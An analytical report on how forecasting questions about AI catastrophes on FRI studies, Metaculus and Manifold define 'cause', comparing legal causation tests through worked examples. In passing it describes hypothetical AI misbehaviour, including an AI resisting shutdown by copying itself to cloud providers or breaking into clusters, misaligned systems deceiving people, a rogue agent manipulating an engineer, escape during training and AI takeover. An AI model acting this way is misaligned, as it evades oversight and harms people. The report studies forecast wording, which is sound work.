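| Main question | All but 5,000 people | AI is "a proximate cause" | Proximate cause |
| HS40 | 1,000 | Harm "would not have occurred in the absence of AI systems" a company used | But-for |
| JC70 | 100,000 | AI "played a major role" in developing a weapon | Substantial contribution |
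| HN50 | None, but a weapon able to kill 100,000 | AI "was used to create" the weapon | Any contribution |
| PV50 | 100 | An AI system is "the cause of the death" | Unclear, with an exclusion for human error and malice |
| HN70 | 10,000 | AI is "the cause of death" | Unclear |
| CX50 | More than 1 million | AI systems "cause the deaths" | None stated, with an exclusion for intended deaths |
| JL50 | 200 | AI systems "cause at least one event" that kills | None stated |
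| ZD40 | 1,000 | AI systems "have caused accidental damage" | None stated, with an exclusion for intended harm |

In HS40, PV50, JL50 and ZD40, a large financial loss can satisfy the harm condition in place of the deaths. A software failure that costs billions and hurts nobody could therefore count, so a forecast on any of these questions is not a forecast of deaths. Most of the questions also add conditions about something other than harm. For example, PV50 resolves Yes only if Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of AI models, also believes that nobody will be able to fully interpret the largest models by 2060.

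### Where the wording is explicit

HS40 is the clearest but-for question in the study. It requires a company with a value or revenue of at least $1 billion to cause 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage by 2045. A panel of experts must then conclude that this would not have happened without the company's AI systems. Within the next five years another event must meet the same conditions and do the same general type of damage.

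The panel has to imagine the company without its own AI, which is easier than imagining a world without AI. But the question doesn't specify what the company would have used instead. Suppose a hospital chain's triage software sends home 1,000 patients who then die. The software is a but-for cause of their deaths if a nurse would otherwise have admitted them, but not if the chain is so short of nurses that they would have died in the waiting room. HS40 also requires the company to have "caused" the harm before the panel considers the AI's role, but it doesn't define "caused".

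JC70 requires AI to be linked to a weapon rather than to the deaths. A state must kill at least 100,000 people in a war with a contagious biological weapon, and AI must have played "a major role" in developing it. The question counts these deaths even though the state's decision to use the weapon is a clearly deliberate intervening act, and even if the state's scientists could have made the weapon without AI. "Major" is as vague as "substantial", so it is open to Scalia's objection that nobody can specify how large a contribution must be. The final condition doesn't involve AI. Superforecasters must see at least a 5% chance that biological weapons will kill more than 500 million people in wars by 2075. A war that AI helped to make deadly could easily fail that condition, so the question could resolve No even if AI's role was major.

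HN50 has the broadest causal wording. Its weapons condition requires only a credible report that someone used an AI to create a weapon capable of killing 100,000 people. Using AI to organize a laboratory's records might be enough, and nobody has to use the weapon.

McCaslin and colleagues print each interviewee's original suggestion above the question they made from it, and the causal link often changed between the two. For example, JC70 began as "Biological warfare with extremely risky agent", with no mention of AI, and the condition about AI's role was added later.

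HN70 changed in the opposite direction. The interviewee proposed an AI-related death toll of 10,000 or more, whether from an accident that nobody foresaw or from a "malicious actor (including the AI itself)", which would include a terrorist who uses AI. The final question is only whether AI is "the cause of death" of 10,000 people within a year. Someone who reads "the cause" as Michigan's Supreme Court read "the proximate cause" would attribute the deaths to the terrorist and so exclude a case that the interviewee wanted to include.

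### Where exclusions do the work

PV50 also uses the phrase "the cause", but the rest of the sentence makes a strict reading hard to defend. It excludes an incident if later analyses attribute it "entirely to human error/malice". This exclusion would be mostly redundant if "the cause" meant the only cause or the most direct one. It makes more sense if deaths that are partly the fault of humans still count.

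"Entirely" is still hard to apply. People choose to build and switch on every AI system, so a determined investigator could describe almost any AI accident as a chain of human mistakes. In the pathogen accident from the start of this report, an inquiry might blame the man who made the pathogen and the people who neglected the air filters, and treat the AI's advice as only a tool. PV50 would then exclude all 2,000 deaths. If the inquiry never established what had happened, the exclusion would not apply, because it requires investigators to attribute the incident to humans. Doubt about human blame therefore favours a Yes, provided that AI already counts as "the cause".

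CX50 and ZD40 both exclude some deaths because someone intended them, but they differ in whose intentions matter. CX50 counts deaths only if a panel finds that no human with "at least nominal control" over the AI's relevant decisions intended them. If a general orders autonomous weapons to kill a million people, those deaths are therefore excluded. If a saboteur feeds the weapons false radar data so that they attack a city, the deaths he intended would still count, because he has no control over the weapons' decisions.

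ZD40 covers "accidental" harm, which it defines as harm "unintended by the groups that designed or deployed the AI systems". The man who opens a vial of his pathogen in a railway station did not design the AI and, on an ordinary reading, did not deploy it. His 2,000 murders would therefore be accidental under ZD40, as long as the AI counted as a cause. Under CX50's exclusion, a panel could reasonably say that the attacker controlled the AI's part in the plan by typing the prompts, and so exclude a similar attack that killed a million people.

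CX50's exclusion matters more than the others because of how the superforecasters used the question. McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with popular ones from forecasting websites by how much each answer would be expected to shift a person's extinction forecast, and CX50 ranked first. All of that information depends on the question's causal clause, which consists of a single undefined verb.

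An invented forecaster shows what the verb can do. She gives AI-caused extinction a 1% chance. At first she reads CX50 as covering only AI systems that act by themselves, gives that event a 2% chance, and would raise her extinction forecast to 11% if it happened. If it didn't happen, her forecast would be about 0.8%. She then decides that CX50 also covers wars in which faulty AI advice was one cause among several. She gives those another 6%, and they would leave her extinction forecast at 0.8%. Her forecast after a Yes is now:

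(2% × 11% + 6% × 0.8%) / 8% ≈ 3%

Her opinions about AI haven't changed, but a Yes would now raise her estimate to about 3% instead of 11%. A researcher who saw only the two answers might conclude that she had become much harder to alarm.

JL50 has no exclusion that narrows the word "cause". AI systems must "cause" an event that kills at least 200 people or does $2 billion of damage by 2040, and another such event must follow at least two years later, by 2050. The interviewee had described misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers didn't want, whose deceptive behaviour killed people while politicians showed little interest. The final wording doesn't require misalignment, deception or neglect by politicians. Two airliner crashes a few years apart, each deadly enough and caused by an ordinary fault in an AI autopilot, would meet its conditions.

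JL50 gives the release of an infectious agent as an example of a series of events, and the pathogen accident described earlier involved such a release. Under a but-for test AI caused that release, but under a directness test the broken filters did, and JL50 gives forecasters no way to choose between the two tests.

### Panels, officials and fractions of an event

FRI often assigns difficult judgements to expert panels, but not always the judgement about cause. HS40's panel decides the counterfactual. In JC70, either a panel of AI and biological weapons experts or credible news reports can establish that AI played a major role, and the question doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. CX50's panels decide whether anyone intended the deaths and whether the world's response was adequate, but nobody in particular decides whether AI caused the deaths. PV50 relies on unnamed "subsequent analyses",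 and JL50 and HN70 name no one.

A panel also needs a voting rule, and McCaslin and colleagues wrote one into some of their other questions. A question about whether extinction-level pathogens are feasible requires agreement from at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists, and one about an arms race between states uses a 50% majority. HS40 requires only that the panel "concludes", so if six of its ten members think the deaths would not have happened without AI, the resolver still has to decide whether that counts as the panel's conclusion.

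HB30, a question about AI in nuclear weapons systems, can resolve Yes in one way that doesn't require a panel. A country must suffer a malfunction in its nuclear control system or a launch from its own arsenal, and a current or former official must state that an AI system "caused" it. This is easy to check, because a researcher only has to find the statement. But the statement is a poor guide to what happened, because officials would have a strong incentive to blame the software after an accidental launch.

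The XPT had a more careful method for a similar problem in its question about laboratory leaks, which asked for the expected number of leaks that would kill at least 1,000 people by 2050. As Williams explains, nobody may ever know for sure where a disease came from, as with Covid. For each outbreak with enough deaths, FRI would therefore ask experts how likely it was that the pathogen had escaped from a laboratory, and count that probability as a fraction of an event. Three outbreaks with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90% would count as 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.8 events, whereas counting every outbreak with a probability above one half would give two.

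This works well when the facts are in doubt, but it would work less well for the pathogen accident, where they are not. If half the experts said AI had caused the deaths and half said it hadn't, an average of 0.5 would reflect disagreement about the meaning of "caused". FRI would first need to give the experts a test for causation, and then ask how likely it was that the event met it.

In another XPT question, about secret bioweapons programs, forecasters predicted what share of an expert panel would agree that a given country had one. A question writer could similarly ask what share of a panel would agree that AI had caused 1,000 deaths. That question could be resolved without defining "cause", but forecasters would partly be predicting how the panelists would define it.

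### The Roots of Disagreement study and its critics

FRI's follow-up to the tournament brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to argue for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the main question the "ultimate question": "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?"

The report defines existential catastrophe in detail. Humanity must either go extinct or suffer an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100, meaning that the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, for at least a million consecutive years. The glossary has entries for existential catastrophe, the measures of disagreement and even "flash forecast" (a forecast that should take about ten minutes), but not for "cause".

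A separate survey in the same study asked about the next thousand years, and its wording came closer to a causal test. Rosenberg and colleagues summarise its outcomes as AI causing extinction intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse; misalignment halving the population; and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. Because extinction through misuse is included, AI still counts as the cause when a person uses it to kill. FRI worded the outcomes so that no event could count under more than one.

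As summarised, however, the list treats misuse unevenly. Using AI to kill everyone would count as extinction through misuse, but an attack that killed 60% of humanity would count only if the survivors were miserable enough, because the population outcome mentions only misalignment. The population outcome also may not require any deaths, since a misaligned AI could halve the population over a thousand years by causing people to have fewer children.

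When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, readers' complaints about its definitions were mostly about outcomes and capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the emphasis on extinction was confusing and possibly misleading, since he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. He also objected to a question about when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". He couldn't tell whether this would count as having happened if people followed AI advisers that faithfully represented their interests, gradually turned themselves into artificial intelligences, or chose well-behaved AI successors.

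That objection is close to the problem of causation. If people follow good advice from an AI, both the AI and the people help determine what happens, and "primary" requires somebody to rank their contributions. The wording is a substantial-contribution test with an unusually high bar, and it includes no method for comparing advice with a decision.

Another reader got stuck on a question about dangerous capabilities, which required an AI system to resist attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. This could mean paying several cloud providers to host spare copies of itself or breaking into secure private computing clusters. The reader thought the second would be far harder and would take a team of human engineers.

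Josh Rosenberg answered Greenblatt for FRI in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*. He explains that the team had wanted to stay close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After several interviews with experts, they could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for that phrase or for an "unrecoverable dystopia", so they settled on extinction or collapse, with the agreement of some of the people most concerned about AI. This is a reasonable defence of the outcome they chose, since a population count is much easier to check than lost potential, but it doesn't help determine whether AI caused a collapse.

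In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, FRI conceded part of the criticism when it listed possible improvements to the study. It accepted that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. In the exchange with Rosenberg, Greenblatt suggested a further condition: the AIs in control must either be ones nobody intended as successors, or be intended successors that turned out to be badly misaligned. He regretted that the definition had to be so complex. His condition excludes takeovers that people wanted, and to apply it someone would have to work out whether the people who handed over control would later wish they had kept it.

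## How Metaculus and other public platforms word causation

In August 2024 FRI put part of its *Conditional Trees* study on Metaculus, where anyone could answer it. McCaslin and colleagues posted the main extinction question, four of the most informative indicator questions, and four pairs that each combined one of these indicators with extinction. Metaculus users had been forecasting AI catastrophes since 2018, on questions worded quite differently. Manifold also has many such questions. Its users bet on them, mostly with play money, and the person who writes a question usually decides how it resolves.

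### The extinction question's fine print

lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, uses a bare "cause" in the headline. The fine print is much more specific. An event counts if it wouldn't have happened, or would have been "extremely unlikely", without the "substantial involvement of AI" at some point in the year before it. The fine print expresses this with the lawyers' phrase "but for".

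This wording goes back to the XPT. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues explain that the tournament treated extinction as due to AI if AI was "the direct or proximate cause of the deaths", and they describe the scope of that phrase in the same words as the Metaculus fine print. The XPT's causal test therefore has elements of all three legal tests.

The fine print applies a slightly loosened but-for test. Let q be the chance that the event would have happened without AI. A strict but-for test requires q to be zero, but the fine print also counts events that would have been "extremely unlikely" without AI. It gives no figure for that phrase, so a forecaster can't tell whether a q of 1% is small enough. For extinction this rarely matters, because hardly anything else could kill nearly everyone in a given year. The exception is overdetermination. If an asteroid is two weeks from hitting Earth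 and an AI system kills everyone before it lands, q is close to 1 and the answer is probably No.

The word "substantial" excludes some deaths that a plain but-for test would count. Suppose an AI scheduling tool happens to give a terrorist the night shift in a virology laboratory, where he would never otherwise have been alone, and he starts a pandemic. The pandemic would not have happened without the tool, but few people would call the tool's involvement substantial.

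The one-year limit takes the place of a proximity requirement. Courts look at what came between a cause and a death, such as a free human choice or a bolt of lightning, but here only the length of time between them matters. If someone designs a virus with an AI model in March 2040, the AI's involvement falls within the limit if the virus wipes out humanity by the following January, but not if he stores the virus until 2042 before releasing it.

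When a collapse is slow, "the event" can be read in two ways. Suppose AI systems destroy most of the world's food supply in 2060 and the population falls below 5,000 in 2066. AI's involvement meets the timing requirement if "the event" is the destruction of the food supply, but it may have ended years too early if "the event" is the day the population falls below 5,000.

FRI's indicator about mass deaths, CX50, became Metaculus question 27036, *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024). The question asks whether the policy response will be insufficient if those deaths occur. In FRI's study, a Yes required both the deaths and an inadequate response. Because the Metaculus question is conditional on the deaths, a high forecast doesn't indicate how likely they are.

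The verb also changed, from "cause the deaths" in FRI's criteria to "kills" in the headline. "Kills" normally suggests a more direct link. A shop that sells a gun to a murderer may be one cause of a death, but we wouldn't say that the shop killed anyone. Someone who goes by the headline could leave out a war that began with bad AI advice, while someone who remembers the study's wording could include it. The same event appears as "an AI catastrophe" in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market based on the same study, and the questions are described there as "only slightly edited" from the study.

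### Catastrophes "due to" AI

Question 1495 in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, which opened in October 2018, is whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The threshold is a loss of at least 10% of humanity within five years, the same as the XPT's. The criteria require the catastrophe to result "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)".

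This wording is closest to a substantial-contribution test with a high threshold. A judge following *Burrage* would probably read "result" as requiring but-for causation and "principally" as adding a further requirement, but most forecasters aren't lawyers and may simply ask what mattered most. Even then, "principally" has two readings. Suppose a panel assigns 40% of the responsibility for a nuclear war to an AI warning system, 35% to the president who believed it, and 25% to a broken radar. The AI qualifies if "principally" means "more than anything else", but no cause qualifies if it means "mostly", because none has more than half of the responsibility.

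The series also has questions on nuclear war, biotechnology, climate change and nanotechnology, and the high bar may be meant to ensure that a disaster with one principal cause counts under only one question. That wouldn't settle whether the war just described belongs under AI or nuclear war, since nuclear weapons killed the victims.

The headline also doesn't match the criteria, a kind of mismatch that Metaculus tells writers to avoid. The headline says "failure-mode", which suggests that something went wrong, while the criteria say "deployment", which doesn't. If an army's autonomous weapons kill a tenth of humanity exactly as ordered, the catastrophe results from deployment without any failure. If a model breaks out of its developer's computers during training and kills as many people, there was a failure but arguably no deployment.

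Question 2513 in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will "reduce the human population by 95% or more". The first 10% of humanity must die within five years, but the series allows 25 years for the rest of the decline. This adds a second causal link, from the catastrophe to the later deaths, and the headline doesn't include a test for it.

Suppose an AI shuts down most of the world's electricity and 15% of humanity dies within a year. Over the next two decades, the survivors fight over farmland until only one person in twenty is left. Under a but-for reading, the AI catastrophe caused all those deaths, because the wars would not otherwise have happened. A forecaster who requires a direct link would attribute the later deaths to the people who fought the wars and answer No.

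### How "unexpectedly" works

Two other Metaculus questions ask whether, before 2032, there will be "an event precipitated by AI malfunction" that does a certain amount of harm. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage, and the other at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, in 2021 dollars. Either question can therefore resolve Yes without anyone dying.

"Precipitated", which isn't the name of a legal test, could mean that the malfunction started the chain of events and the harm wouldn't have happened without it, or that the malfunction was the immediate trigger. Suppose an AI system gives a false flood warning and 100 people die in the crush to leave a stadium. The deaths count under the first, but-for reading, but they might not under the second, because the immediate trigger could be the person who fell on the stairs.

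An early draft, in the LessWrong thread *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, where the drafter asked for help, used the phrase "an event precipitated by AI" instead of the word "malfunction". One commenter brought up MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The commenter didn't think MCAS was AI, but imagined a similar system with a weak AI component, and wanted the question to distinguish AI that turned out to be untrustworthy from AI that worked reasonably well but that people had used badly. The published wording makes roughly that distinction, though the comment may not have prompted it.

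The criteria require an AI system to behave "unexpectedly". They leave out disasters that a human told the AI to cause, and disasters that come from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system properly. All this operates on top of the causal clause. A resolver first has to find that AI precipitated the event and only then applies the other conditions:

counted events = (precipitated by AI ∩ unexpected behaviour) − (ordered by a human) − (due to negligence)

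These conditions can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects at most one AI-precipitated disaster of the required size before the deadline and gives it a 60% chance. If it happens, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI's behaviour will have been unexpected and that nobody will have ordered the harm. If both are true, she thinks there is a 40% chance that investigators will find no negligence. The conditions should then lower her forecast from 60% to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%, even if she is certain what "precipitated" means.

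It isn't obvious whose expectations count. MCAS followed its programming when a faulty sensor gave it false readings, but it surprised the pilots, many of whom didn't know it existed. AI developers now publish long lists of their models' known faults. If the developer's expectations count, the more faults it discloses, the fewer disasters can qualify. The list hardly matters if users' expectations count, because few users will have read it.

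The negligence condition has the same weakness as PV50's exclusion for human error. A strict resolver could use it to exclude almost every AI accident, while a lenient one would exclude only those where nobody had made a reasonable effort.

In court, a victim's case is stronger if the harm was foreseeable or the defendant was careless. Under these two conditions, foreseeability and carelessness count against a Yes instead. The malfunction questions therefore roughly cover the disasters for which a victim would find it hardest to win compensation in a negligence suit.

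Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* shows this reversal even more clearly. The AI's actions must be "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators", and an incident doesn't count if the operators knew about the risk and ignored it. So if a company's engineers warn their managers that an AI system might poison a city's water and the managers run it anyway, any resulting deaths don't count, even though a court would probably find them easy to attribute to the company.

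### "Rogue" systems and public attribution

Some newer questions put the exclusion in the description of the AI. Metaculus' *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously*, a draft awaiting moderators' approval at about the start of 2025, was about deaths before 2050, with thresholds from 100 to a million. Its only causal wording is the verb "cause", and the words "rogue" and "acting autonomously" narrow the question most. If an AI agent ignores its instructions and persuades an engineer to open a dam, it has gone rogue, but it is debatable whether it acted autonomously, since the engineer had to agree to open the dam.

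A 2025 Metaculus question about fraud, whose criteria Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* repeats, requires proof that the AI acted without explicit instruction. An AI system must scam a human out of at least $500, and somebody must confirm that nobody explicitly told it to do so. If the instructions are lost, the question resolves No, whereas in FRI's PV50 doubt favours a Yes. Applied to deaths, this condition would probably exclude many real cases, because logs disappear and people who gave such instructions have good reason to deny it.

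dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, replaced causation with public opinion. Their headline has no but-for test and no minimum contribution, only the condition that people have "widely attributed" the disaster to a cyberattack by AI. This spares the resolver a technical investigation, but people can widely attribute a disaster to the wrong thing. The question resolved No in January 2025.

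### What Metaculus tells question writers

Metaculus has no rule about what "cause" means, but it tells question writers to define their terms and not to worry about being too pedantic. One of its examples of a question that fails the clairvoyance test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even a clairvoyant would have trouble telling such a goal from one the creators supplied. A question that used the word "rogue" would have the same problem.

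In such cases, the guidelines suggest replacing a vague question with several specific, testable ones. Someone worried about rogue AI could ask separately whether 1,000 people will die in a single incident involving an AI-controlled machine, whether an official inquiry will find that the AI disobeyed an instruction, and whether the inquiry will find that the deaths would not have happened without the AI. Each question is easier to resolve than the original, but unless they are linked, all three could resolve Yes because of different incidents.

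Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* discourages criteria that rely on another Metaculus question, because readers then miss terms that affect the answer. It also advises against making a resolution depend on whether a person or group says particular words. One of its examples of a poor question is whether a US federal body will conclude that Covid came from a laboratory in Hubei. Officials under pressure choose vague phrases, and forecasters then argue about whether they are strong enough. An official statement about an AI disaster would raise the same difficulty.

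Even when a question names a source, Metaculus assumes that forecasters are predicting the true answer and not the source's opinion, unless the question's author stresses otherwise. If the named agency blames an AI system for a death and its report later turns out to be wrong, administrators should by default resolve the question according to what actually happened. This rule works for measurements such as global temperature, but a causal claim may have no true answer until someone chooses a test of causation.

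The demand for definitions is in tension with the rule that a headline should match its criteria, and with the checklist's advice to remove any complicating detail that doesn't make the question more insightful. A causal definition is almost always a complicating detail, so a writer who wants a tidy question may cut it. Once the question is open, Metaculus strongly discourages changes because people have already forecast on the old wording. Moderators can explain in the comments how they read an unclear "cause", but administrators still make the ruling.

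People outside Metaculus have argued about how a resolver should handle bad wording. In the discussion of *Systematizing Epistemics*, a LessWrong essay about resolving forecasts, one participant agrees that a question's spirit should override its letter when the two conflict, but finds that principle too vague as it stands and warns that explicit rulings on unusual cases sometimes make a question worse. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices* uses the term "spurious resolution" for an event that fits a question's text but not its purpose. Its example is a question about deaths in the South China Sea, where several countries have rival claims. The question could have resolved Yes because a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat.

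Self-driving cars are the most likely equivalent for AI. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If AI drove every car and was a thousand times safer than human drivers, around 1,200 people would still die each year. A question about total deaths caused by AI could resolve Yes because of those deaths, even though AI had prevented more than a million others.

### Three clauses from Manifold

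In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini poses roughly 30 questions to get people to replace vague opinions about AI with claims that could turn out to be wrong. He asks for probabilities on half of them and 90% ranges on the others, and offers to send forecasters a yearly reminder of their answers.

One of his questions reappears as Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*. Forecasters estimate how many thousands of people an AI system will kill, or how many billions of dollars of damage it will do, within three days. The AI must be "the primary cause", which forecasters can think of as "who is legally (or morally) at fault". The AI caused the deaths from a bridge collapse if it designed the bridge and no human reviewed the design. If an engineer who knew that the system makes mistakes reviewed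 the design and signed it off, the engineer caused them.

The signature therefore works like an intervening act. The signature would make no difference under a but-for test, because the bridge would still be standing without the AI's error. Carlini also defines an "AI System" as one that receives no human input, which makes deaths from joint work by people and machines even harder to count.

Fault is an awkward test of whether a machine caused a death. Courts don't treat AI systems as legal persons, so the party legally at fault for a crash would be a manufacturer, an owner or another driver, and a literal count of deaths for which AI was at fault would always be zero. Carlini counts deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault, so he evidently wants forecasters to ask who would be at fault if the AI were a person. Even then, the legal and moral answers can differ. A manufacturer may have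 to pay for a defect that nobody could have discovered, though few people would think it had done anything wrong.

The question combines deaths from separate crashes within the three days, which can make a safe technology look lethal. At 1.2 million road deaths a year, about 10,000 people die every three days. If AI drove every car, was ten times safer than human drivers, and was at fault in half of the remaining deaths, it would be responsible for about 500 deaths every three days, even without an unusual accident.

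Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives* applies a but-for test, requiring that the incident "should not have happened if the AI wasn't involved". The incident must also be a "direct consequence" of the AI's decisions, actions or output. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so 60 deaths and $400 million in destroyed property would together reach the $1 billion threshold.

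The creator's general rule and examples use three different comparisons. The general rule compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI's involvement. An unintended strike by AI-led weapons counts only if it wouldn't have happened under manual direction, so the comparison is with the same operation run by people. A cyberattack counts only if it "shouldn't be possible" without AI, which is a stricter condition. If human hackers could have carried out an attack but wouldn't have bothered, AI would be a but-for cause of the damage, but the attack would fail this condition.

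"Direct" also covers more than the word suggests. Another of the market's examples is a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves, and these deaths count even though each suicide is a deliberate human act. It isn't clear how this fits with the market's rule that separate incidents can't be added together.

The third clause comes from Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths*. The headline uses only the word "blamed", but the criteria are stricter. An official report, or credible coverage of such a finding by a major news organisation, must state that the use or misuse of an AI system was "a primary cause of those deaths, not just a minor factor". A finding that attributes the primary cause solely to human error or to a fault in other equipment doesn't count.

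A minister's statement at a press conference blaming an AI system would satisfy the headline but probably not the criteria. The phrase "a primary cause" also allows a death to count when a human did the killing. The AI must have been directly involved in the chain of events, for instance by controlling a vehicle or by advising that it was safe to proceed. General effects on mental health don't count unless an investigation ties a countable number of deaths primarily to a particular system.

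The clauses on both sites sort roughly as follows.

| Question | Causal wording | Closest test | What else narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population below 5,000 (Metaculus, 2024) | "but for" AI's "substantial involvement" | But-for, with a minimum contribution | One-year limit |
| Global catastrophe (1495) | "principally from" AI deployment | Substantial contribution, high bar | "Failure-mode" in the headline |
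| Near-extinction (2513) | The catastrophe must "reduce" the population | None named | An AI catastrophe must come first |
| A million deaths (27036) | AI "kills" | None named | FRI's original excluded intended deaths |
| Malfunctions before 2032 | "precipitated by" | None named | Unexpected behaviour, no human orders, no negligence |
| Rogue AI (Metaculus draft) | "cause" | None named | "Rogue" and "acting autonomously" |
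| Infrastructure disaster | "widely attributed to" | Public attribution | Must be a cyberattack |
| Carlini's question | "the primary cause" | Proximate cause, through fault | Human review shifts the blame |
| $1 billion or 100 lives | "should not have happened" without AI | But-for and directness | Use of AI as a mere tool |
| AI "blamed" for 1,000 deaths | "a primary cause" | Substantial contribution | A published finding |

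### Rulings made after the betting started

On Manifold, creators often clarify a question after people have bet on it. In February 2025 the creator of Manifold's $1 billion market ruled that a deliberate disaster counts if a person tells an AI system to cause it and leaves the planning and control to the AI, but not if the AI is only a research assistant. This ruling would exclude deaths caused by the man who made a pathogen on an AI model's advice, even if he could never have made it without the model. If he had told an AI agent to arrange everything, the deaths would count on Manifold, but the Metaculus malfunction questions would exclude them because a human gave the order.

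The question's creator found fake videos and AI-written libel harder to classify. A campaign started by people would count if AI mostly ran it, but not if AI were used as a tool like Photoshop. For anything in between, the question resolves N/A, and forecasters receive no score even if they were right about every fact.

In December 2025 somebody asked the creator of Manifold's "blamed" market whether it would count if a large fleet of self-driving cars, though safer than human drivers, eventually killed 1,000 people. The creator replied that it would, as long as the deaths were blamed on the AI. This seems to conflict with the criteria, which require one incident or "a clearly linked chain of incidents", because crashes in different cities over several years are linked only by the software. The ruling also makes the event much more likely, although the creator doubted that self-driving cars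 would kill many people.

The description of Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans in under three months* only repeats the title. One commenter thought this was most likely to happen if somebody used an AI system to build a pandemic, and asked, "Would that even count?" A forecaster who shares that view could give very different probabilities depending on the answer. Under Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable agentic deaths from AI*, a user asked whether 100 deaths from an AI medical assistant's errors over several months would be enough, or whether AI had to blow up an office building. The creator had put off deciding how to identify the deaths.

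The wording has not become more uniform in 2026. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is a market on damage of more than $100 million this year. Its description, which an AI system wrote, requires the AI to have "directly" caused the damage. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity* is about which organisation's AI would be responsible, and its test depends on the situation. If several systems act jointly, every organisation whose system was a "necessary" contributor is responsible, which is a but-for test. If one system derives from another, the maker of the final system that "materially enabled" extinction is responsible. If people use an AI as a tool, its maker is responsible unless the AI's part was "trivial".

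In April 2026 the creator confirmed that several organisations could resolve Yes at once. This covers cases where two systems were both needed to cause the deaths, but not cases where either would have been enough. If two companies' systems each release a virus that would have killed everyone by itself, neither system was necessary, so neither company would count under the rule for joint action.

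## The same events judged under each test

The table below shows the result of applying each of the three tests to six events. Three are invented, so their facts are exactly as described. The other three are real, and their entries show only what courts and investigators had established by early December 2026.

| Event | But-for? | Substantial contribution? | A proximate cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
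| AI advice brings a pathogen attack forward by two years | Yes, for deaths in those two years | Probably | Yes by foreseeability, no by directness |
| An AI alarm and a conventional alarm each trigger a nuclear launch | No | Yes | Only if the resolver waives the but-for test |
| A war over AI chips | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| The strike on a school in Minab, Iran | Unknown | Anonymous officials say that over-reliance on AI contributed | Disputed |
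| A suicide after long chatbot use | No finding | No finding | No finding |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Yes, on the verdict | Yes, on the verdict | Yes, on the verdict |

### Three invented events

Suppose five trained biologists are making a virus and would have finished it in March 2042. An AI model solves a problem that had held them up, so they finish in March 2040 and release the virus on purpose. It kills 50,000 people that spring.

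Without the AI's advice, nobody would have died of this virus in 2040, so all 50,000 deaths pass the but-for test if the question's deadline is the end of that year. If the deadline is 2050, the answer depends on how the resolver counts. If she considers each victim separately, she could say that nearly all of them lost at least two years of life, and courts treat hastening a death as causing it. If she compares totals, she would find about 50,000 deaths by 2050 with or without the AI and conclude that the AI added none.

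Investigators in a real case wouldn't know for certain that the group would have succeeded without the AI. Suppose they read the laboratory notebooks and estimate an 80% chance that it would have carried out an attack before 2050. The AI then raised that chance from 80% to 100%, so it added an expected 0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000 deaths. A resolver who asks whether the AI "more likely than not" made the difference would count zero deaths.

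The other two tests are easier to apply here. Solving a problem that would have delayed trained people for two years is a large contribution, and the group's own skill doesn't make it smaller. The entry is only "probably" because the same two years could come from many small conveniences, such as faster literature searches, and readers will disagree about whether those add up to a substantial contribution. For proximate cause, the biologists' decision to release the virus breaks the chain of causation under a directness test but probably not under a foreseeability test, because AI developers already check their models for this kind of misuse.

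The nuclear case is a pure example of overdetermination. A country runs an AI warning system alongside an older one that applies fixed rules to radar signals. Both falsely report an attack at the same moment, and the country's standing orders are to launch if either system reports one. The missiles would have been launched even if only one system had raised the alarm, so under the but-for test neither false alarm caused the war. The substantial-contribution test counts both alarms because each was enough to trigger the launch, just as courts count both of two fires when either would have done the damage by itself. The AI is also a direct cause, because nobody's free choice intervenes between the alarm and the launch, provided that the resolver doesn't require the but-for test to be met first.

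If the orders instead allow a launch only when both systems agree, each false alarm becomes a but-for cause. American practice is closer to this version, since the United States looks for confirmation from both satellites and ground radar.

Suppose either alarm is enough to start the war, but the AI's comes four minutes earlier and the missiles have left before the older system reports anything. The AI alarm alone started the war, but without it the war would have begun four minutes later. Hardly anyone would accept that AI didn't cause this war. A question writer who agrees should add that a cause still counts even if a backup would have had the same effect.

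In the third case, one country invades another to seize the factories that make the most advanced AI chips, and 200,000 people die. Both armies use ordinary weapons. The invader's leaders would not have attacked if the factories had made only chips for cars and phones.

This war passes the but-for test if the comparison is with a world without AI, but fails if the question is about "an AI system", because removing any single system would not have changed the war. A question about "AI" that uses the broader comparison would also count the death of a builder who falls off the roof of a data centre.

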